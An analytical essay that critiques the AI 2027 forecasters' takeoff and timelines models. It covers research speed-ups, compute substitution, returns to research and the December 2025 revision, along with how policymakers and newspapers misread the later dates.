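Take the step from the superhuman to the superintelligent researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it takes about 10 years of human research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and another 5 to reach the superhuman researcher. Total effort therefore grows by a factor of 1.5, from 10 years to 15. By their definition, the gap to the superintelligent researcher is twice as wide. If multiplying total effort by 1.5 always brings the same gain in ability, the company has to do it twice more:

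15 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 33.75.

Subtracting the 15 years already spent leaves about 19.

With a constant speed-up of 25, those 19 years would take nine months. But the AI improves along the way, and the speed-up climbs to 250. If it climbs exponentially from *a* to *b* as the work gets done, then *H* years of human work take

T = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Here that is 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10, or 0.3 years. The same formula gives five months for the four human years of the step before, and two months for the 95 years of the step after. Altogether, 118 years of human research fit into about ten months. The simulation's total is somewhat longer because the ranges are so lopsided.

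The speed-ups come from small surveys and a good deal of guessing, as Kokotajlo and Lifland admit. A superhuman coder might get code written 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Abundant coding labour could also let a team use all the company's chips for a while without leaving them idle as it writes code, or run smaller experiments and stop the failures early. The guesses for these effects multiply to 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded down to 5. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman researcher, a later milestone. They rejected that figure because it "feels too high" and settled on 25, since two calculations based on surveys gave 26 and 24.

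The figure of 250 is based on answers from eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median estimate was that a company of top researchers would make 3.25 times as much progress as a company of median ones, purely through better judgement about experiments. The superintelligent researcher is two such gaps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, which raises the speed-up from 25 to 250.

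### Why one year holds so many decisions

The arrival date barely affects this calculation, so with the same inputs, officials would have about as little time to act if the superhuman coder arrived later. Kokotajlo and Lifland reason that most obstacles to a superhuman researcher in 2027 would also have prevented a superhuman coder by then, but that reasoning influenced their guesses and is not part of the formula.

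Changing the speed-ups has a much larger effect. At a constant speed-up of 5, the 118 years of human work would take almost 24 years. If the speed-up grew to 25 and stayed there, the work would take about five years. The scenario can therefore fit this work into a year only if AI keeps getting better at AI research long after it has matched the best humans. That continued improvement is the part of the forecast furthest from anything anyone has measured.

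The story's plot was fixed before the model was finished, and it moves about four months faster than the model. The FutureSearch forecasters expected a slower takeoff. Their medians for the two steps up to the superintelligent researcher add up to about a year and a half, compared with seven months for Kokotajlo and Lifland's. The 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, even though the simulation treats every speed-up as exactly known.

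### Can labour replace compute?

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander divides the obstacles that sceptics raise into limits on AI progress, such as compute, and limits on automating the economy, such as the time it takes to build factories. Compute is the more direct threat to the takeoff forecast because AI companies test ideas by training models, and a million extra researchers cannot run more training on the same chips.

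Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this in their speed-ups. They asked a group of AI safety researchers how fast their work would go with a tenth of the compute, and the median of six answers was 60% of the usual speed. They lowered this to 40%, because research at leading companies uses more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtyfold cut. (Their formula gives 26%, so this small error makes the estimate more cautious.) Someone who thinks 30 times faster has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought, so making every researcher 30 times faster speeds up research only about 7 times. Adding 30 times as many researchers, each as good as the company's best, brings the total speed-up to 26 times, after a deduction for the blind spots that copies of one AI share.

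Extending the survey answer in this way assumes that every tenfold cut in compute reduces research speed by the same proportion. Under that rule, adding labour always speeds up research, with diminishing returns but no ceiling. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's rule amounts to σ = 1. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of compute caps research speed however much labour a company adds.

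An example shows how much depends on this number. Suppose that labour and compute carry equal weight, and labour grows thirtyfold while compute stays fixed:

| σ | Growth in research effort | Growth with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 12-fold | unlimited |
| 1 | 5.5-fold | unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.9-fold | 2-fold |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As chips became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used more compute per employee, and they inferred σ from the size of that response. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes.

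But researchers at these companies need experiments close to the size of the newest models. Those models grew so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of these experiments it could run, they estimated a σ of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

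The same 27 data points therefore support opposite answers, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it always equalled a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that if it changed, the estimate based on experiments could be badly wrong.

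Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as equally good, so neither estimate captures the effect Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on most, which is that better researchers choose better experiments and so learn more from the same chips. Critics who invoke Amdahl's law argue that if researchers spend 10% of their time on something AI cannot speed up, research can never go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply similarly that an AI that picks experiments twice as informative doubles progress without doing any task more quickly.

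That answer is logically sound, but it does not show how much the choice of experiments can improve. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume there is room for at least a thousandfold improvement over the best humans, mainly because they see no sign that differences between researchers shrink towards the top. A reader who doubts this has no good reason to accept a 250-fold speed-up, and the estimates of σ are too poor to show whether even a 25-fold speed-up is possible.

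### When the loop sustains itself

Even with enough compute, ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. To see where the balance lies, let A stand for algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, a company can train an equally capable AI with half the compute. Let R be research effort. In a standard model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones,

growth rate of A = k × R^λ / A^β.

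Here k is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly each advance makes the next one harder. With a fixed human staff, R stays the same while A rises, so growth slows.

Now suppose that AI takes part in the research, and that each 1% gain in efficiency raises research effort by e%. R is then proportional to A^e, and the growth rate is proportional to

A^(λe − β).

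Growth speeds up as A rises if λe is larger than β, or, dividing by β, if

(λ/β) × e > 1.

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, usually written r. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, so e is 1 and the condition becomes r > 1. If r is below 1, progress keeps slowing even though no human is holding it back. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the mathematician I. J. Good overlooked this possibility when he wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion.

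The most prominent estimates of r come from Tom Davidson, who has published on the question with the research organisation Forethought. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, his best guess was 2 in 2022 and 1.2 by early 2025. Their own calculation implies about 4. All these values pass the test, but they lead to very different takeoffs. Kokotajlo and Lifland take the gap between the median researcher and the superhuman researcher to be about a fivefold gain in ability, so crossing it requires total effort to grow by a factor of 5^(1/r). Their method, with the speed-ups left unchanged, then gives these times for the step to the superintelligent researcher:

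| r | Growth in effort per gap | Human-only years | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5-fold | 19 | under 4 months |
| 2 | 2.2-fold | 89 | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 3.8-fold | 520 | 8 years |

A loop can therefore sustain itself and still leave governments years to act. Much of the debate is about whether r exceeds 1, but the scenario requires r to be well above 1.

Kokotajlo and Lifland defend their higher figure by arguing that Davidson mostly measures how much less compute new algorithms need to match old results, when he should also count results that old algorithms could never have reached with any amount of compute. They compare this to chess, where the champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best programs. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for such gains, but they consider that adjustment too small.

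They may be right, but nobody has measured the missing part, and it accounts for most of the difference between months and years. They also keep r constant within each step, although they expect it to fall as software approaches its limits. Those limits are also unknown. GATE, a model by the research organisation Epoch AI, caps the total software gain at 10,000-fold by default, while Davidson's model allows a trillionfold gain. Even so, Davidson is not predicting a gentle takeoff, since he gives a 50% chance that full automation would compress three years of ordinary progress into one.

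### How strong was the loop in 2026?

Until AI can do all the research, e is harder to determine. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which better software adds research effort: it makes AI labour cheaper, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. If AI labour only gets cheaper, the tasks left to humans soon limit progress. The model omits compute bottlenecks, so it can identify conditions for a takeoff but cannot show that there would be enough computing power for one.

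Cunningham and eight other economists measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They found that each additional point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency or training compute. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year, so they put r at 1. The loop then sustains itself only if each new point also makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to it raised research productivity by 15%.

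Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model of early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's effect on engineers' productivity was doubtful, but in 2026 Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, well short of 15%.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam put the shortfall much higher, writing that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The 9% and 15% figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a factor of only 1.7. But Cunningham and colleagues call the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and it applies only to people's work, which is one input to research. If labour makes up a third of the total, as one estimate of training costs suggests, a fourfold gain for staff raises research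 effort by a factor of 1.6, or 3% per point rather than 9%. The loop is then five times too weak, at the bottom of Naam's range.

Other reasonable choices push the result the other way. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. If research effort still triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those points would account for a 19% gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and mention OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. In a METR (2026) note, Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

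Naam's factor is a defensible estimate of the loop's average strength since early 2025, and good evidence that a self-sustaining takeoff had not begun by then. It is weaker evidence about a takeoff that starts with AI doing all the coding, as in AI 2027. Diminishing returns would remain even under full automation, as Naam argues, but r already includes the growing difficulty of finding ideas, whereas full automation would change e. Measured progress also sped up soon afterwards. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes METR's estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate.

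Naam's follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is about the effect of adding more AI workers. Experiments suggest that extra agents help a company solve more problems at once but add little on the hardest ones. This is a serious objection to models that assume twice as many copies would do twice the research. It matters less for Kokotajlo and Lifland, who assumed that 30 times as many researchers would make research only three times faster and expected larger gains from better judgement.

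Other economists share Naam's doubts. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises an analysis in which Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. It also includes a reply from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI to progress in AI research as it did in mathematics, where it went from unreliable arithmetic to research problems in about three years. The comparison is encouraging for coding and theory, but testing a new way of training large models may take weeks on thousands of chips, whereas checking a proof by computer takes little computing power.

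### Spurts, ceilings and the time to train a successor

The loop may also pass the test for a while and then fail it, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, the total would only halve. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

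The time needed to produce each new generation of AI also limits how fast progress can become. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth cannot become infinite at a fixed date unless this time rapidly shrinks towards zero. In the takeoff forecast, the superintelligent researcher does a year's worth of human research in a day and a half, far less time than a large training run takes today. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the AI systems in their story mostly continue training instead of starting from scratch. That shortens each generation but does not bring the time close to zero. Still, Ord also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, and AI 2027 requires only a very fast year.

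### Slow adoption outside the laboratory

Many sceptics focus more on the rest of the economy than on research. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, because people, companies and institutions such as hospitals take a long time to adopt even very useful inventions.

This objection to the takeoff forecast works only if progress inside the laboratory depends on adoption outside it. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett tried to show that it does. They noted that research and development explains only about 20% of the growth in labour productivity, and argued that AI research requires so many different abilities that companies might automate it after most other work. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply in the supplement that most of AI's economic value may well come from outside research and development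 eventually, but that AI companies will automate their own research early because they have the strongest incentive to do so, they have the data to train on, and the work happens on computers. The spread of AI coding tools supports their view that this automation will come early.

Slow adoption could still slow the loop, because customers' payments help buy the next generation of chips. This affects long-term growth more than the takeoff in AI 2027, since Kokotajlo and Lifland already assume that the supply of compute does not grow. Their takeoff requires a company that can build a superhuman coder with the chips it has and keep those chips running for a year.

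Data is a harder problem. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out that AI can produce its own training material in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. Much other work lacks such a check, so AI may have to learn it from real-world use, and only as fast as people adopt the technology. Cunningham and colleagues model this case, in which progress accelerates in AI's ability to improve algorithms but not in the abilities that matter to the wider economy. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

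Kokotajlo and Lifland expect most skills to carry over from AI research to other cognitive tasks, so they count the extension to all of those tasks as half the distance between the superhuman and the superintelligent researcher. If they are wrong, the step to full superintelligence could take years, and Agent-5 would not win over the government and the military within months of its creation. But the superhuman researcher, the stolen weights and the committee's vote all come earlier in the story, and slow adoption in hospitals and factories would not delay them.

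## December 2025: the rebuilt model and its later dates

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its separate timelines and takeoff models with a single model that runs from the present to superintelligence. The new model's forecast for the full automation of coding was three to five years later than the April model's, mostly because of changes to the modelling rather than new evidence about AI.

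### From time horizons to effective compute

The new model still relies on METR's time horizons, but it extrapolates them over effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If software becomes ten times more efficient while training compute stays the same, effective compute grows tenfold.

One of the developers explained the conversion in a reply on LessWrong, under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). METR's chart pairs each time horizon with a release date. The developers estimate how effective compute would have grown with human researchers alone, and use that estimate to replace each date with an amount of effective compute. They then extend the trend until the horizon is as long as the forecaster thinks an automated coder needs. The effective compute at that point becomes the requirement for the automated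 coder.

Suppose, with invented figures, that effective compute grows tenfold a year and time horizons double every six months. Each doubling then requires about 3.2 times as much effective compute, so ten doublings require 100,000 times as much, which takes five years at the current rate. Ten doublings would take ten years if companies ran short of chips and growth slowed to 3.2-fold a year, or two and a half years if AI sped up research enough to raise growth to a hundredfold a year.

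Lifland's median for the current doubling time was 5.5 months, a month longer than in April. He also thought an automated coder would need a horizon of about 125 years, up from 10 in April, even though the milestone was now easier. Kokotajlo called 125 years "complete overkill" and used a lower number. Both assumed that each doubling would probably take less effective compute than the one before, so the rebuilt model kept the superexponential curve in a new form.

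### How partial automation feeds back

A second curve gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. It is S-shaped and reaches 100% at the automated coder milestone. The forecaster sets another point on the curve by estimating how much AI helps programmers today. With Lifland's inputs, AI was making software research only 1.1 times faster at the end of 2025.

AI that does half the coding tasks does not remove the need for programmers, because the other half still has to get done. The model lets one task substitute for another only slightly. If AI does a share *f* of the tasks at no cost and the programmers concentrate on the rest, the formula multiplies coding labour by

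1 / (1 − f)^1.5.

People and AI systems working in parallel also duplicate effort and wait for one another. To allow for this, the model takes roughly the square root of the result:

| Share of coding tasks automated | Growth in coding labour | Growth after losses from parallel work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 90% | 32-fold | 5.6-fold |
| 99% | 1,000-fold | 32-fold |

These are upper limits, because AI is at first only somewhat faster than people at a newly automated task. Most of the gain arrives close to full automation.

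The model then combines coding labour with the compute available for experiments. The elasticity of substitution between the two was in effect 1 in the April takeoff forecast. In the new model its median is about 0.87, so there is now a ceiling on what extra labour can achieve, though nobody knows where it is. Thomas Kwa's summary of the model, posted under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, gives the developers' 90% range for research speed with unlimited coding labour as 2 to 201.

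In the model, research effort is the output of experiments multiplied by research taste, which is skill in choosing experiments and learning from them. More research effort makes software more efficient, again with diminishing returns. More efficient software raises effective compute, which lets AI do more of the coding, and the loop repeats.

### Research taste and the path to superintelligence

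The developers give the median human researcher a taste of 1 and the best in a thousand a taste of 3.7. An AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations with each doubling of effective compute. The AI replaces every researcher it surpasses, and the company's taste is the average of whoever is left, so an AI that beats only the weakest researchers makes little difference. The AI becomes the superhuman AI researcher when it matches the best researcher.

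The same equations continue to superintelligence. How fast they get there depends largely on whether better taste can keep accelerating research without more compute or better coding. Let *m* be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and let β measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. With compute fixed, the growth rate of software efficiency *S* is proportional to

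S^(m − β).

If *m* is larger than β, growth keeps speeding up, which the developers call a taste-only singularity. The condition has the same form as the test for a self-sustaining loop in the Jones model, with taste in place of the number of AI researchers. Each doubling of AI's speed-up of research then takes

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. Lifland's medians, 0.248 for *m* and 0.315 for β, give a *b* of 1.2, so from taste alone each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In the April takeoff forecast, *b* was about 0.7. Only 17% of the new model's runs are that aggressive, although 38% have a *b* below 1.

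The AI Futures Project attributes most of this difference to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. It based the estimate on how fast AI had moved through the range of human performance on other measures. This is more evidence than the April forecast had, but none of it measures how well AI chooses experiments at an AI company.

One commenter on LessWrong thought the model's whole conception of taste was wrong. The commenter argued that researchers acquire taste by running experiments, and that it becomes less useful as the field changes and old lessons stop applying. If so, a shortage of compute slows research both by limiting the experiments and by limiting what AI can learn about choosing them. Kwa questioned the model's assumption that each standard deviation of taste multiplies the value of research by the same factor. He had no idea whether a researcher nine standard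 deviations above the median would really find ideas 50 times better. Lifland replied that a survey of 12 people roughly supported the rule within the human range, and that the full model also limits taste. The survey cannot support the rule beyond that range, where the later part of takeoff happens.

### Where the extra years came from

With every input at Lifland's median and superexponential growth in both models, the April time-horizon method gives January 2027 for the superhuman coder and the new model gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five years roughly as follows:

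| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New estimates of other inputs, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Compute and human staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |

If the April method uses plain exponential growth instead, it gives September 2028 and the delay shrinks to three and a quarter years.

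The largest item combines two changes. The new model includes diminishing returns to research, which the April model left out, and it gives AI a smaller role in progress toward the superhuman coder. About half of the second change comes from fixing the bug in how the speed-up grew, and the other half comes from choosing a more pessimistic curve.

Little of the delay came from news about AI. The clearest example is the 0.6 years added because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland's April medians implied, and even that figure leaves out a strong result by Claude Opus 4.5 on the 50% horizon. Some of the delay also predated December, since Lifland had already allowed for diminishing returns in his May revision. The new date was therefore mostly evidence that the April date had been badly calculated, and only weak evidence that AI progress had slowed.

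### What became of titotal's objections

While preparing the new model, its developers published a longer reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They still disagreed with most of the criticisms, but the new model changed much of what titotal had attacked. It assumes much smaller speed-ups before full automation and does not use RE-Bench. Readers can change the inputs on a website and see the resulting curve, instead of relying on a drawing. Because horizons now depend on effective compute, the model is less likely to count AI's help with research twice.

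The rebuilt model still uses a superexponential curve. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa reports that a single input, which sets how much easier each doubling gets, can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. When Kokotajlo tried plain exponential growth with his own inputs, his forecast moved from 2029 to 2034. It moved back to 2030 when he also used the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent data.

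The developers now defend the curve mainly by arguing that the time horizon must become infinite at some point, an argument Lifland and Jurkovic had doubted in April. Another commenter replied that this is a fact about the measuring scale. It describes how horizons relate to ability, but it can't be used to predict how soon the ability will arrive or how much of it a company needs to replace its programmers. Lifland answered that a very long horizon would be direct evidence of an automated coder. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the curve could reach infinity at a low level of effective compute or a very high one.

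Kokotajlo was nervous about the time-horizon trend too. He did not know whether the required horizon was one month or 100 years, and he noted that METR seemed to have used more skilled people to time its longer tasks. He also feared that METR would have to stop measuring horizons by 2027 because tasks would become too long and expensive to test. He would have preferred to extend a trend in coding uplift, but there was too little data in December 2025. The developers added that option later, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

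Kwa built his simpler model partly to avoid time horizons. It has 8 inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. In it, AI automates a growing share of research tasks but never all of them, and people do the rest. It includes neither superexponential growth nor research taste. Kwa assumed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in January 2026 and that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. His median date for automating 99% of AI research was 2032.

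This makes the early 2030s look less like a by-product of one strange curve. But METR presents the model as a simplification of the AI Futures Model, with inputs that are educated guesses drawn partly from other forecasts, so it is not an independent confirmation. Kwa, who spent about 15 hours on the model, doubted that anyone could test it against the past, because AI automated very little research before 2025. Titotal's demand for such a test is therefore hard to meet even for a much simpler model.

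### The medians, and which of them can be compared

The AI Futures Project published a history of both forecasters' medians for AGI in January 2026. These are all-things-considered forecasts:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2028, from 2027 | – | The benchmarks-and-gaps argument, and probably a slowdown in pretraining, the first stage of training |
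| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031, from 2032 | Lifland: the two methods put the superhuman coder in 2027 and 2028 |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 | Corrections to the timelines model, and downlift |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – | Conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*; Lifland: early results from the new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model, with each forecaster's adjustments |

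The last row may not reflect a change of mind. In November both men gave only a year, which the history records as the middle of that year, so Kokotajlo appears to move five months later and Lifland six months earlier. Kokotajlo said in December that he was mostly following the model over his own intuition, which was still that the automated coder was less than five years away. His adjustment to the model is also unclear, because he keeps its median date on the AI Futures Project's site but adds a year in the LessWrong version, putting the automated coder in 2030.

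The table covers only AGI, so its dates are not comparable with those for coding. The coding milestone also changed in December, from the superhuman coder to the weaker automated coder. With Lifland's inputs, the new model gives late 2030 for the automated coder and 2032 for the superhuman coder. Comparing his April date for the superhuman coder, August 2027, with the new date for the automated coder suggests a delay of about three years, but the delay for the superhuman coder is about five. Several newspapers made a different mistake by comparing the old mode with the new median.

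Even the AGI column is not fully consistent, because Kokotajlo's entry for April 2025 comes from a statement about the "intelligence explosion" that predates the precise definition of TED-AI.

### A later date but a faster takeoff

Lifland adjusted his model's date for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might still contain mistakes and because companies might run short of good training data. He had reason to suspect mistakes, since by December he thought his own April date for the superhuman coder looked more accurate than the model's earlier one.

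For takeoff he made the opposite adjustment. The model leaves out AI that designs better chips, builds more of them and automates other parts of the economy. Lifland thought that a takeoff of a year or more would leave time for these to matter. He also expected companies with abundant AI labour to choose research that needs less compute. Mistakes in the model probably made takeoff look too fast, in his view, but these omissions outweighed them. The figures below give the chances for the whole period from automated coder to superintelligence:

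| Length of takeoff | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| More than 3 years, or never | 57% | 40% |

According to the AI Futures Project, the two adjustments make Lifland's median about a year and a half later than the model's for the automated coder and a year and a half earlier for AGI. This shortens the gap between the two medians from about five and a half years to two and a half. (The gap is not the median time between the milestones, because both distributions have long tails.) Lifland's forecast therefore gives governments less time after the automated coder arrives than the model does, even though he expects it to arrive later.

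Runs of the model range from a takeoff of a few months to an intelligence explosion that stalls until companies acquire more compute. Kwa reports that the median run takes five years to go from automated coder to superintelligence, while Lifland's own median was two years and Kokotajlo's was a year and a half. In 38% of runs, takeoff from the superhuman coder is at least as fast as the April forecast's median of about a year. Very slow takeoffs are less common than in the April forecast because compute keeps growing in the new model and can improve AI when better software cannot.

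In the model, an early start and a fast takeoff tend to go together. Among runs that reach the superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a *b* below the April value, twice the share among all runs. This is partly because some inputs speed up research both before and after that milestone. A later date also slows takeoff directly, because the developers expect compute to grow more slowly in later years. One of them tested this by delaying the automated coder to about the start of 2040 in two ways, by making doublings harder and by making the current doubling time longer. Takeoff lasted four years and two months both times, compared with 2.7 years in a run where coding was automated earlier.

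Kokotajlo was not sure that this link between date and speed was right. If AGI takes a long time, companies will have enormous amounts of compute by then, and the first methods that work may use it wastefully. AI researchers could then quickly make those methods far more efficient, which would make a late takeoff extremely fast. He trusted the model less on takeoff than on dates, and expected arguments about how to model takeoff to matter more over the following year than any new data.

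## November 2025 to January 2026: how officials and the press read the delay

Most people outside the field heard about the later dates in two bursts, one after a remark Kokotajlo made online in November 2025 and one after the release of the rebuilt model at the end of December.

### A chart and a reply

In November, a chart circulated online showing a new coding model below *AI 2027*'s time-horizon curve. Kokotajlo agreed with the person who posted it. According to the AI Futures Project, he wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, and that he now usually gave his timeline as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". He added that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario.

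The chart was weak evidence of a delay. Lifland had apologised for *AI 2027*'s curve months earlier because it lay at the very edge of the simulation's runs, so a model could fall below the curve and still roughly match the April forecast. Kokotajlo's reply contained little new information, since his median had already been the end of 2029 in August.

The second half of his reply surprised many readers, who learned only then that *AI 2027*'s lead author had already expected AGI to arrive later than 2027 when he published it. Transformer included the remark in *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025*, along with the response "bro what" from Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee.

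Kokotajlo then posted a fuller account, which a reader copied into the comments on Zvi's newsletter. He explained that his co-authors had already expected AGI later than he did when they began writing, and the next post in the thread gave his full probability distribution. The notice on the scenario's front page went up on 22 November.

### Krishnan's complaint and Marcus's argument

Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was among those who noticed the delay. According to Marcus, Krishnan was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods". The phrase is Marcus's, and he had panned the scenario from the start, so it may be harsher than anything Krishnan wrote. Transformer also cited Krishnan in an entry on how talk of "imminent AGI" had gone out of fashion.

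As Marcus describes it, Krishnan complained that the authors had misled people about what they believed. That complaint about candour does not by itself show that any policy should change. An official who had supported a measure only because AGI was certain to arrive in 2027 would now have to drop it, but one who had supported it because AGI might arrive within a few years would have much the same reason as before.

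Marcus went further, writing that the country had built its "entire national policy (such as it is)" around an idea without sound analysis behind it, and was rebuilding its economy around the same myth at enormous expense. He said AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was", and that even Kokotajlo now agreed it would probably not arrive this decade. He called for the country to reconsider a great deal, economically, intellectually and politically.

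The claim about Kokotajlo is narrowly defensible, since a median in the middle of 2030 puts slightly less than half of the probability before the start of that year. The claim about Trump's term doesn't follow, because that term ends in January 2029 and a median only loosely constrains how much probability lies well before it. The invented forecast used in the first section to explain mode and median gives a 42% chance of arrival by the end of 2028. Moving 12 points of probability from 2028 and 2029 to the years after 2030 pushes the median past 2030, but lowers the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 only to 36%. Kokotajlo's real numbers were different, but "around 2030, lots of uncertainty" does not rule out 2028.

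Marcus's criticism of the quality of the analysis was better supported. The April timelines model contained a serious bug and left out diminishing returns to research. But these flaws only remove a reason to believe in an early date. To show that AGI is far off, Marcus would need evidence of his own, and the only new evidence in his post is Kokotajlo's revised forecast, which came from the same people whose methods he rejects.

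He also repeated an objection from April 2025 that the future could conceivably unfold as *AI 2027* describes but is vastly more likely to unfold differently. This is true of every detailed story about the future. Lifland made the same point on AXRP, saying that vague claims are more likely to be true but detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to examine. The new median did not strengthen the objection. It also has no bearing on the critic's complaints that the scenario works as marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, or that the podcasts that influence the White House would not let him reply.

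Marcus names no policies, so it is also hard to tell which ones he had in mind. He says that many of the scenario's talking points resonated in Washington, but they could have done so without determining any policy. The White House did pursue federal preemption of state AI laws, which would stop states from regulating AI themselves. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that an official named Baasch worked on this alongside Krishnan and David Sacks, the other leading adviser on AI. Someone who expects AGI soon might favour preemption to keep ahead of China, or oppose it to keep some safety rules in force. Moving the expected date from 2028 to 2030 doesn't settle which position is right.

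His demand is most reasonable when applied to spending. A company that borrows to build data centres, assuming AGI will pay for them by 2028, is in trouble if AGI arrives in 2031, even if the rest of the forecast is right. Governments can make similar bets. But this argument applies only to decisions that depend on AGI arriving by a certain date, and most preparations for a dangerous technology don't depend on that. A regulator that takes three years to set up would be too late if AGI arrived in 2028 but ready if it arrived in 2030, so the later date makes it more useful to set one up.

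Letting policy follow the latest median also creates a practical problem. Axios reported in June 2026 that Sacks had already left for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and that Krishnan planned to leave by the end of the month. By then the forecast dates had started to move closer again. A government that had relaxed in November because Kokotajlo's median was later would have had to reverse itself within about half a year, with some different officials.

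### The postponed end of the world

The January coverage began with the business magazine Inc, whose article *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) opens by claiming that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. In AI 2027, the AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030, and only in one of the two endings. April is the month the scenario was published, in 2025. Inc then reported that Kokotajlo now expected superintelligence in 2034 but did not know if or when AI would destroy humanity. It presented this uncertainty as a retreat, although AI 2027 had already left the outcome open by giving two endings.

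On 6 January the Guardian followed with the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The word "possible" makes this more careful than Inc's version, but it still treats extinction as a scheduled event that an expert can postpone, when only a forecast of AI's capabilities had changed. The Daily Mirror was less careful and promised to reveal "exactly how long is left".

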